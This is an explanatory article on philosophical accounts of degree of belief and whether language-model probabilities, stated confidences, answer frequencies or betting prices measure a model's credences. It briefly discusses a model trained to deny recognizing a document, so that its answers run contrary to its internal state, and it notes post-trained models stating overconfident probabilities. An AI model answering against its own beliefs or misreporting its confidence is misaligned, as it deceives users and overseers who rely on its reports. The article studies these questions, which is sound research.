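# Philosophical theories of degree of belief and whether they fit language models

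## What a degree of belief is and which numbers a language model gives

A degree of belief, or credence, is how confident someone is that a claim is true. Philosophers usually write it as a number from 0 to 1, so a person who is 80% confident that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. Credences are the main subject of Bayesian epistemology, which studies how confident people should be and how evidence should change their confidence. Economists use the same kind of number to explain choices under uncertainty.

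Large language models produce numbers that look like credences, or degrees of belief. A model computes a probability for each word that might come next in a text, and it can also write "I am 75% sure" in an answer. Researchers often treat such numbers as the model's confidence. Whether they are right depends partly on what a credence is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some define credence through bets or preferences, others through the causes and effects of a mental state, and a few deny that it can be defined in simpler terms.

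### Credence, proposition and outright belief

Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake pedal. In each case she believes a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as an English sentence and its French translation do.

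The physicist believes both propositions outright, meaning that she takes each to be true. Yet she stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, and she would not stake it on fusion. She might also read about new difficulties in reactor design and become less sure of fusion while still believing in it. Her credences reflect both facts, which a description of only her outright beliefs would leave out. She has a higher credence in the brakes than in fusion, and her credence in fusion falls when she reads about the difficulties.

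Numbers can represent a person's confidence if that confidence has enough structure. A common objection is that people have no numbers in their heads, which Titelbaum compares to rejecting the temperature scale because molecules carry no numbers either. Confidence may sometimes lack the necessary structure. For example, someone can be more confident that a party will lose an election than that it will win, with no fact about exactly how much more. Language models, by contrast, contain many numbers, but it is an open question whether any of them measures confidence in a proposition.

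A credence is also different from a belief about a probability. Someone who is 90% confident that it will rain has an attitude of that strength to the proposition that it will rain. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 90% has an outright belief about chances, which they could hold firmly or with some doubt. The two often occur together, because people who trust a forecast tend to match their confidence to it, but a person can have one without the other. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability*, discusses Amy, who is 50% confident that her package has arrived. She knows that it either has or hasn't, so she thinks the objective chance that it has arrived is either 0 or 1.

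Lennertz nevertheless defends the minority view that every credence is a thought about probability, where "probability" means how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. In the standard counterexample, Amy has conclusive evidence about whether a package arrived, but she cannot decipher it. A mathematician tells her that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, and she does not know whether it is. She can reasonably be about 50% confident that the package arrived, even though she knows that her evidence settles the matter. Lennertz replies that Amy may *accept* a middling probability, using it to guide her actions without committing herself to its truth. This reply preserves the view but replaces ordinary belief with a looser attitude.

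A language model that writes "there is a 90% chance of rain" may be repeating a forecast, so reading the sentence as a report of the model's own credence needs further support.

### The probability axioms and probabilism

The mathematics of credence starts from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is the case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a proposition is the set of those possibilities in which it is true. With finitely many possibilities w₁, …, wₙ and a credence function c, the axioms are:

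- Non-negativity: c(wᵢ) ≥ 0 for every possibility.
- Sum to one: c(w₁) + … + c(wₙ) = 1.
- Additivity: for any proposition A, c(A) is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make up A.

Suppose someone has credence 0.30 that tomorrow will be rainy and windy, 0.60 that it will be rainy and calm, 0.04 that it will be dry and windy, and 0.06 that it will be dry and calm. These credences sum to 1. By additivity, the credence in rain is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, and the credence in wind is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. The axioms also require that the credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, and that the credence in a proposition never exceed the credence in something it entails. Rain with wind entails rain, so the credence in rain with wind, 0.30, cannot exceed the credence in rain.

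Credences that satisfy the probability axioms are coherent. A person with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation is incoherent, because the two sum to 1.05 rather than 1. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent. Most Bayesians accept it, though they defend it with different arguments, some about betting losses and others about accuracy. Because probabilism is a norm, people, and perhaps models, can have credences that violate it. It also doesn't settle which coherent credences to have, since a credence of 0.9 in rain and a credence of 0.1 in rain can each belong to a coherent set.

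### Three kinds of number from a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score xₖ for each token k in its vocabulary and turns the scores into next-token probabilities by the formula pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting the user can choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates how researchers get a candidate for a credence from these probabilities. They give the model the text "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and take the probability of the token "True". At any temperature the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, so they obey the probability axioms. But they are probabilities of possible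 next tokens, and their coherence does not guarantee that credences derived from them will be coherent over propositions about films or the weather.

A verbalized probability is one that the model writes in its answer. For example, a model may reply "75%" when asked how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It generates this reply like any other text, by repeatedly sampling a token from its next-token probabilities and adding it to the text. The written figure therefore need not match any probability inside the computation. A model can write "75%" even when the tokens in that figure had a low probability.

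The third kind of number, the sampled frequency, comes from asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In Keeling and Street's illustration, a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs seems highly confident, whereas one that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times seems only about 40% confident in Fincher. For one-token answers under plain random sampling, the frequencies approach the next-token probabilities as the number of runs grows. Longer answers are harder to count because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

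What these numbers reflect depends in part on how developers trained the model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights to reduce the prediction error. The resulting base model continues texts plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its responses, so that it favors helpful, honest and harmless answers. They may also use tasks with checkable answers. A base model could thus give a common misconception a high probability because people often write it down. Post-training could lower that probability, but this would not by itself show that a belief had changed. Millière and Buckner also warn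 against concluding that a model can only predict tokens because it learned by predicting them.

### Real states or summaries of choices

Mentalists and behaviorists disagree about what kind of thing a number for a degree of belief would describe. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) uses the example of a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. An economist explains the trip by saying that he wanted coffee and believed that the café had some and the office had none. For a mentalist, the belief and the desire are real states that help to cause the trip, even though nobody observes them directly, and Dietrich and List compare them to electrons. For a behaviorist, talk of beliefs and desires is a compact way of describing the man's pattern of choices, and two theories that predict the same choices do not differ in content.

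Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers typically favor the mentalist reading and economists the behaviorist one. He thinks mentalism is better when the theory describes how agents behave, but behaviorism is indispensable when it prescribes how they should choose. Dietrich and List defend mentalism by distinguishing a theory's evidence from its subject matter. Archaeologists examine pots to develop theories about the societies that made them, and choices can likewise be evidence for mental states. However, Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even philosophers who want everyday psychological explanations should read preferences behaviorally.

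The two readings require different evidence about a language model. A behaviorist needs the model's choices to be consistent enough for a set of credences to summarize them, and can ignore how the network produces them. A mentalist can use the model's choices, the probabilities it states and measurements of its internal activity, but treats all of these as fallible evidence of a further state, the credence itself. On the mentalist reading, a model could choose as if it had a credence of 0.7 without having one.

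### What researchers mean, and what they measure

Keeling and Street, both of Google Research, defend three claims about the credences that researchers attribute to language models. One is that researchers generally mean these attributions literally, as statements about the model's own degrees of belief. Keeling and Street argue that the attributions look literal and that researchers offer measurements to support them. They also reject two other interpretations. Researchers attribute confidence about all sorts of subjects, so "the model is 75% confident" can't be shorthand for a next-token probability, which would cover only propositions about which token comes next. Researchers also want more than useful, calibrated figures, where calibration means, for example, that 80% of the propositions given a probability of 80% turn out true. Many say that they want honest models, and they point out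 that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own that the figure could misrepresent.

This is good evidence about researchers who state such an aim. It is weaker evidence about an engineer who only wants a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong, and Keeling and Street allow that some attributions are not literal. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates credence from its measurement. It defines a model's confidence as its credence that an answer is correct, and treats that credence as hidden. The credence can be inferred from sampled frequencies only by assuming that the model generates answers in proportion to its credences.

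Keeling and Street read the attributions in the mentalist way because researchers cite reports and answer frequencies as well as, or instead of, consistent choices. They add that researchers suppose models have the same kind of state as people, but in a digital system rather than a nervous system. They think models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models write about their own confidence, because models learn to imitate human language by mechanisms unlike those of human speakers. They give more weight to the finding that a small separate network, called a probe, can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether statements are true. But the activity might carry information about truth without being a belief, and a belief-like state might not come in degrees. They also consider whether credences best explain what models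 can do, and find the argument incomplete.

They also claim that the usual measurements may miss a model's credences even if it has them. A verbalized probability is one of many that the model might have produced. Sampled frequencies change with the temperature and with rules that exclude unlikely tokens, so a user can make a model look more consistent without changing the model. Next-token probabilities apply to tokens, and there is no agreed bridge principle, or rule for converting them into a number for a proposition.

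Some of these objections are stronger than others. A measurement that varies randomly can still be useful, as a bathroom scale that wavers by half a kilogram still shows roughly what someone weighs. Keeling and Street suggest that many reports clustered around 95% might indicate a credence near 95%, and that sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded avoids the distortions they describe. But they find no account of why the answers should follow the credence at all. Millière and Buckner state the conclusion more strongly, summarizing the paper as an argument that all three methods are unreliable.

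The paper dates from July 2024 and uses GPT-4 and Gemini as its examples of current models. A later study, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether an observer could use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. It found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. The result strengthens the case for attributing credences to models, but how much depends on the account of credence. Someone who thinks that having a credence consists in being predictable in this way will count the result as direct evidence, while a mentalist will still want to know what inside the model produces the pattern.

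### Six accounts of credence

On the betting account, the prices at which an agent would buy or sell bets on a proposition determine its credence in that proposition. Preference-based accounts start from an agent's choices among options of all kinds and look for the probabilities and values on which those choices maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. A functional-role account identifies a credence by its typical causes, such as evidence, and its typical effects, such as the actions it produces in combination with desires. Interpretationists hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behavior. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* cites David Lewis and Donald Davidson as the leading sources of this approach. Primitivists hold that credence is a basic notion that bets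 and preferences may help measure but cannot define. Comparative accounts start from an agent's being more confident in one proposition than in another, or equally confident in both, and introduce numbers only where those comparisons have enough structure to support them.

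## Getting one number for a proposition

Every account of credence needs a number to test, and a language model doesn't directly supply one for a proposition. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) explains why the probability of a sentence expressing the proposition, found by multiplying the next-token probabilities along it, is a poor choice. That probability measures how likely the words are as text, so it depends on the sentence's length and wording and need not reflect whether the model treats the claim as true. "Fincher directed Fight Club" would usually get a much higher probability than a long-winded sentence expressing the same proposition. Researchers therefore often ask the model about the proposition, look at the probabilities of its answers, and use a bridge principle to turn those into a credence.

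### Three bridge principles

Suppose someone asks a model "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model divides its probability among the possible answers like this:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.54 |
| Other assents, such as "Sure" | 0.09 |
| All dissents, such as "No" | 0.24 |
| Hedges, such as "Probably" | 0.08 |
| Everything else | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street examine three principles that could apply here. In the formulas, s_X is a question the model answers by affirming or denying the proposition X.

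The simple bridge principle sets the credence equal to the probability of "Yes": cr(X) = P(Yes | s_X). In the example this is 0.54. But a model can also affirm a proposition with "yes" in lower case, "sure" or "absolutely", and there is no good reason to count only one of these words.

The additive bridge principle sums the probabilities of all tokens t that mean the same as "Yes", so cr(X) = Σ P(t | s_X). This gives 0.63. Keeling and Street object that models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of affirmations and denials add up to less than 1. The shortfall can be large. If a model gave 0.90 to declining to answer, 0.09 to assents and 0.01 to dissents, the additive principle would assign a credence of only 0.09, even though the model was nine times as likely to assent as to dissent.

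The normalized bridge principle divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. This gives 0.63 / 0.87, or about 0.72, in the example and 0.90 for the reluctant model. Keeling and Street reject this principle too. It leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but it also leaves out "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express one.

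### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a form of the normalized principle as an account of what a model's credence is. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the summed probability of all the ways of assenting to "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the same sum for dissenting. The probability of an answer several tokens long, like "I couldn't agree more", is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The example again gives about 0.72. Nobody can list every assent and dissent, so Hofweber and colleagues also offer a Yes-No approximation, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). How close it comes to the full ratio may vary between models.

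The proposal applies to every proposition in the same way and uses only the model's own probabilities. It also doesn't need an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", which would change the text the model is continuing.

It also does not build coherence into the definition of credence. A model's probability of assenting to the negation of p can differ from its probability of dissenting from p, so it can have a credence of 0.72 in p and 0.40 in the negation. Hofweber and colleagues would count this as a failure of rationality, which fits the idea that probabilism is a norm believers can violate.

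Such cases are common in at least one model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used the Yes-No approximation to ask the open-weights model Qwen3.8-27B about texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model was more likely to answer "no" than "yes" both to a statement about a label and to its negation. For the label "entailment" (one sentence follows from another), it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and only 0.42 to the statement that it did not. Li and colleagues think the measurement method is partly responsible, because the probabilities the model stated in words erred in the opposite direction.

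### Hedged answers

Hofweber and colleagues don't count hedges toward a model's credence, because they want to be able to ask whether its hedging matches that credence. A model should say "I am certain that p" only if its credence in p is very high. If the phrase counted toward the credence, it would help determine the number it is supposed to match. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the assent to p.

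This is a good reason to want a measure that excludes hedges, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers reveal the credence. In the example, excluding hedges makes little difference, since counting "probably" as full assent would raise the result only from 0.72 to 0.75. But suppose another model gives 0.60 to "probably", 0.30 to "yes" and 0.02 to "no". The Minimal Assent Connection assigns it a credence of about 0.94, although its most likely answer is "probably".

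One could instead give each hedge a weight. Counting "probably" as 70% of an assent would lower the second model's credence to about 0.78. The weights could come from *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which measures the numbers that models attach to such words and compares them with human judgments. However, Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of giving an answer with the confidence that the answer expresses. For example, a model that always says "probably" and a model that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time would both get 0.7, though only the first expresses moderate confidence in each answer.

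### Rewording the question

If credences attach to propositions, two questions about the same proposition should yield the same number. Keeling and Street point out that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Anyone who bases a bridge principle on one of these questions needs a reason for preferring it.

Rewording a proposition can substantially change the probability a model gives it. In the study by Li and colleagues, "the label is not A" and "the label is either B or C" were equivalent, because exactly one of the labels A, B and C applied. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for the two wordings differed by 0.106 on average. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to a set of answer choices across paraphrases of the same sentence. The average correlation was below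 0.2 for every model except one, for which it was above 0.7.

The score an answer gets also depends on the instructions before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. They scored an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Part of this difference may be stylistic, since a model about to write a full sentence gives a low probability to a bare name. A ratio of assent to dissent would remove some of that effect. But the order of the answers also changed, and the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

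Rewording is a greater problem for the Minimal Assent Connection as a definition than as a measurement. The definition can assign two credences to one proposition at the same time. Fixing the phrase "Is it the case that" doesn't prevent this, because p still has to be expressed in a particular sentence. Researchers using it as a measurement can treat differences in wording as a source of error, average over many wordings, and report the spread. With a typical difference of 0.1 between wordings, they could still tell a credence of 0.9 from one of 0.5, but not 0.72 from 0.65.

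### Lying and best guesses

The Minimal Assent Connection fails for a model that answers contrary to its beliefs. If a model has learned to deny recognizing a certain document, "No" has a high probability when it is asked, and the account gives the model a low credence that it recognizes the document, regardless of its internal state. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and limit their account to what they call "revealed belief". They add that it is unclear what lying would be for a language model, because a lie requires a belief independent of the text the model produces.

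A model's answer probabilities can also differ from its credences when it isn't lying. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, consider a coin biased toward heads. Anyone who wants to predict the toss correctly should always answer "heads", so a model with a credence of 0.6 in heads should give that answer with a probability close to 1 if its goal is accuracy. The same reasoning applies to "Is it the case that p?", where a model does best by answering "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5. Wagner and Abend argue that answer probabilities were never supposed to match the share of correct answers, though researchers often find that the probabilities are higher and call this overconfidence.

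The strength of this objection depends on how developers trained the model. Training that rewards good answers favors putting all the probability on the best one, though developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. A base model has a different problem because it learns what people write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

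The objection complicates Hofweber and colleagues' view that pretraining alone generally doesn't give a model beliefs but post-training for truthfulness can. The same post-training may also push the model's answer probabilities away from its credences.

### Temperature and sampling settings

Users can change the candidate number without changing the model or the question. In the formula that turns token scores into next-token probabilities, the denominator is the same for every token. It therefore cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities, which depends only on the scores x and the temperature T:

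P(Yes) / P(No) = exp((x_Yes − x_No) / T)

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "No" has 0.24 at a temperature of 1. Their ratio is 2.25, and the Yes-No approximation gives a credence of 0.69. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio rises to about 5.06 and the credence to 0.84. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the credence to 0.60.

Keeling and Street suggest that there is a principled reason to use a temperature of 1. If a model has credences, they presumably depend on its internal weights and not on a setting that the user picks. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, adjusting the weights to improve the probabilities that the model gives at that setting, so those probabilities are the estimates that the model learned.

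They make a similar argument about top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. A threshold of 1 excludes no tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, "Yes" would be the only token in the set in the example, so the model would answer "Yes" every time.

Training shaped the probabilities that this argument picks out, but it shaped them to predict tokens or earn rewards, so they may still not be credences. Researchers also can't always use the recommended settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or top-p value the user sets. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that the company's interface doesn't provide token probabilities for reasoning models. With such models, researchers have to work from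 the answers.

### What a stated probability adds and loses

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability. The stated probability is about the event itself, so researchers don't have to add up the probabilities of different wordings of "yes". This method also avoids the problem with best guesses. A model that aims at accuracy should always predict "heads" for the biased coin, but it should answer 60% when asked for the probability of heads. They acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they think further training can correct this.

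Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. In the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's 960 stated probabilities took only eight different values, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. They were still more coherent than the Yes-No approximation. The sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.122 for stated probabilities and 0.293 for the Yes-No approximation.

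*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that a stated figure includes only the digits the model produced, not how likely the other digits were. It uses the probabilities of the possible digits to get a finer estimate. For example, if a model had a 0.6 probability of writing "90" and a 0.4 probability of writing "60", the weighted average would be 78. But we would need a further argument to show that the model's credence was 0.78, a figure the model would never state.

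A stated probability is also not simply a report of the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that six summaries of these probabilities together explained only about 10% of the variation in the confidence stated by Gemma 3, a Google model. So it is hard to treat stated confidence and token probability as measurements of the same credence, unless at least one of them is very noisy.

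The stated figure may express a belief about chances rather than a credence. Wagner and Abend describe a speaker's beliefs as a set of propositions, which can include the proposition that a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads. A model that learned the coin had landed heads could still correctly say that the chance of heads was 0.6. Questions about settled facts, such as who directed a film, make this confusion less likely. Even then, the figure could be an estimate of how often answers of that kind are right.

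### What a sampled frequency adds and loses

Counting complete answers is especially useful for models that reason before they answer. Their first token is usually part of the reasoning, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities don't measure the probability of the final answer. Measuring the probability later requires choosing a point in the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked how confident gpt-oss-20b, an open model, was in its final answer to math problems at each step of its reasoning. The confidence was usually close either to its level without any reasoning or to its level at the end, and in most cases a single sentence moved it from one to the other. Counting final answers over many runs avoids choosing a step and accounts for the different lines of reasoning the model might have followed.

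Counting can also deal with different wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The frequency of a group estimates the total probability of all the strings in it:

P(k | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over the strings z that express meaning k in reply to question x.

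Nakkiran and colleagues also partly supply what Keeling and Street found missing, a reason to expect the distribution of answers to carry information about confidence. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning on questions where that meaning is correct only 60% of the time. It would predict text better if it lowered that probability on all such questions. Pretraining should produce this improvement if the model can easily estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The experiments largely supported this. Base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated on trivia and math questions. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident, as Wagner and Abend's argument would lead us to expect.

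This explains why frequencies match accuracy across many questions, but not why the frequency on a single question should equal a credence. When base models reasoned step by step on grade-school math problems, the correct answer was almost always their most common one, but by a narrow margin. A frequency of 50% could therefore reflect how often the reasoning goes wrong, even if the model is nearly certain of its answer whenever the reasoning goes right.

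Sampling also adds error. With 50 runs, an estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06. Whoever groups the answers must also decide whether "probably Paris" counts as "Paris".

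## Reading credences from bets

The betting account takes its numbers from prices, whereas the candidate numbers described so far come from a model's answers to questions. It defines an agent's credence in a proposition p as the price at which the agent would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays 1 if p is true and nothing if p is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 values the ticket at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. She expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more, and at 0.70 she is willing to do either.

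The ticket can pay a prize other than 1. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call a bet fair for an agent if she is willing to take either side of it. If the bet has price C and prize S, her betting rate is C/S. This definition works only if every fair bet on the same proposition gives the same ratio, so someone who would take either side at a price of 7 for a prize of 10 must also do so at 70 for a prize of 100.

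### Definition or measurement

On the strong version of the account, to have a credence of 0.7 in p is to be disposed to trade the ticket at 0.70. On the weak version, the credence is a separate state, and the price is a way to measure it.

Philosophers often attribute the strong version, that bets define credences, to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that this is a misreading. De Finetti said he was giving an "operational definition" of probability, but he meant a criterion for measuring opinions that nobody can observe directly. He also worried that people don't value money in proportion to its amount, that they may not care enough about a bet, and that a bookmaker's presence may give them reasons to hide their opinions. Eriksson and Hájek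 point out in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that worries about money and motivation make no sense if bets define credences, since a bet could then never mismeasure a credence.

Frank Ramsey, the other main source of the account, had similar reservations. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he called the betting method fundamentally sound but neither general nor exact enough. Money matters less to people who have more of it, and some people enjoy or dislike gambling. Offering a bet may also change the opinion it is meant to measure, much as introducing an electric charge can alter the field being measured. In a 1929 postscript, "Probability and Partial Belief", he gave up his psychological reading of subjective probability and read it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

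The two versions differ when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.8 but consistently trades the ticket at 0.40. On the strong version, its credence is 0.4 and the stated figure is wrong, whereas on the weak version either number could be the faulty measurement.

### Finding a model's price

A researcher could look for a model's betting rate as follows:

1. Choose an event that someone can later check, that the model can't influence and that its training data don't already settle, such as whether it will rain in Oslo next Tuesday.
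2. Describe a ticket that pays 100 points if the event happens, name a price, and ask whether the model would buy at that price, sell at it or do neither.
3. Change the price to find where the choice switches. If the model buys at 60 and sells at 70, try 65.
4. Ask about each price many times, always in a new conversation, so that earlier prices can't affect the answer. The switching point is the price at which buying and selling are equally common.
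5. Repeat the procedure with prizes of 1 point and 10,000 points.

If the model switches at 0.65, 65 and 6,500 points for prizes of 1, 100 and 10,000 points, its betting rate is 0.65. If it switches at only 4,000 points for the largest prize, its rate for that prize falls to 0.40, probably because of an aversion to large risks. A model that buys at prices up to 50, sells at 80 or more and declines to trade in between has no single betting rate. It may lack a precise credence, or it may just avoid betting when the expected gain is small.

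The method works only for claims that can be checked, because nobody can settle a bet on a claim that will never be verified. De Finetti accepted this limit and, according to Berkovitz, assigned probabilities only to verifiable propositions. An agent's prices for different propositions must also obey the probability axioms, or the agent is open to a Dutch book.

### Why a price can differ from a credence

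The value of money is one source of error. Suppose the utility of a sum of money, meaning how much it matters to the person who has it, is the square root of the amount. Someone has 49 in total and considers spending it all on a ticket that pays 100 if it wins. Her credence that it will win is 0.7. Winning would leave her with 100, which has a utility of 10, and losing would leave her with nothing. Her expected utility from buying the ticket is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the same as the utility of the 49 she already has. So 49 is the most she would pay, and reading her credence from that price would give 0.49 instead of 0.7.

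The error shrinks when the prize is small compared with her wealth. If she had 10,000, she would pay about 69.95 for the same ticket. But people may not think carefully about a prize that hardly matters to them, so smaller stakes make de Finetti's worry about motivation more serious.

Betting on an event can also change how likely it is. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* presents this as a fundamental problem for that interpretation. An agent's credence in A can differ from her credence that A would be true if she bet on it, and the price she would accept depends on the second. Suppose a runner has a credence of 0.5 that she will finish a marathon. If she held a ticket that paid 100 for finishing, she would train harder, and her credence would be 0.6. If she had sold such a ticket, she would have a reason to drop out, and her credence would be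 0.4. Assuming she values money in proportion to its amount, she would buy at any price up to 60 and sell at any price of 40 or more. Every price from 40 to 60 is fair in Rabinowicz and Eriksson's sense, so her betting rate is undefined.

An offer to bet may also carry information about the event. A bettor who is 70% confident that a horse will win may become less confident when its trainer offers to sell her a ticket on it for 40. Similarly, a model may treat the price in a prompt as evidence about the weather in Oslo, even though it can't affect that weather.

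### Scoring rules

Wakker (2009) discusses a teacher who wants to know what probability a student gives to an answer. Observing many choices between bets is too crude and time-consuming, and if the teacher simply asks, the student may have no reason to tell the truth. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason by setting a penalty that depends on the probability she reports and on what turns out to be true, so that she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her credence.

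The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. If the agent reports r, the penalty is (1 − r)² when the proposition is true and r² when it is false. An agent with credence c expects a penalty of

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r = c. An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Some reasonable-looking penalties encourage exaggeration. If the penalty were 1 − r when the proposition is true and r when it is false, the same agent would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

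The quadratic rule is equivalent to a large collection of bets. Suppose the agent reports r and a computer then picks a ticket price at random between 0 and 1. The computer buys the ticket on her behalf if the price is below r and sells it if the price is above r. Her expected profit is ½ minus her expected quadratic penalty, so the report that maximizes her expected profit also minimizes her expected penalty. De Finetti used both bets and the quadratic rule, and *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* explains that his two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence.

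Because the methods are closely related, they make similar assumptions about the agent. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, who survey the methods economists use, describe them as offering risky choices that encourage truthful reports. People's attitudes to risk can therefore distort the reports. Suppose an experimenter pays 100 minus 100 times the quadratic penalty. Someone with a credence of 0.7, a square-root utility and no other money would maximize expected utility by reporting about 0.65.

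The rule also assumes that the agent has coherent credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If she weights the two possible penalties by those credences, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 0.75/1.05, or about 0.71, instead of her actual credence of 0.75.

### What a model has to win or lose

Both methods assume that the agent cares about the payoff. Experimenters can usually assume that people want more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility for a language model, and hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. In a typical experiment, the winnings are only words in a prompt. An agent that didn't care about them, like Eriksson and Hájek's imagined Zen monk who is indifferent to every outcome, could have credences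 but would have no reason to prefer one price to another.

Hypothetical bets can still be informative. People can say what they would pay for a bet without placing it, and their answers draw on real experience of wanting and spending money. A model's answer might likewise reflect a stable disposition to choose among such offers. But the model might instead estimate the probability of the event and calculate what a bettor with that estimate would pay. In that case, agreement between the price and the model's stated probability is not independent evidence of a credence, because the price was derived from the same estimate.

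A researcher could try to make losses matter without assuming that the model wants money. For example, an AI agent with a limited number of web searches for a programming task could bet some of them. Losing would make the task harder, and the agent's other choices would show whether it tries to save searches. But if the task needs 50 searches, the fiftieth is worth far more than the fifty-first, so the agent's prices could be even further from its credences than in the square-root example.

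Training rewards could also serve as stakes. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each output a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. A developer could set the reward to the profit on a ticket. Buying at price C would earn 1 − C if the event happened and −C if it didn't, and selling would earn the negative of these amounts. An algorithm that maximizes the average reward would push the model toward buying when the probability of the event is above C and selling when it is below. Doubling a reward doubles its contribution to the average, so the square-root problem would not arise.

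But it is not clear that the model wants the reward. Reward changes the weights during training, and a deployed model usually receives none. The training could also create the disposition it was supposed to reveal. It would move the model's switching point toward how often the event had happened in similar cases, even if the model had started with a very different credence. This is a more extreme case of Ramsey's worry about altering the opinion being measured. A defender of the strong version could accept the trained price as the model's credence *after* training. On the weak version, a researcher would also need evidence that the price reflects something that guides the model outside the betting task.

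### Bets on a prediction market

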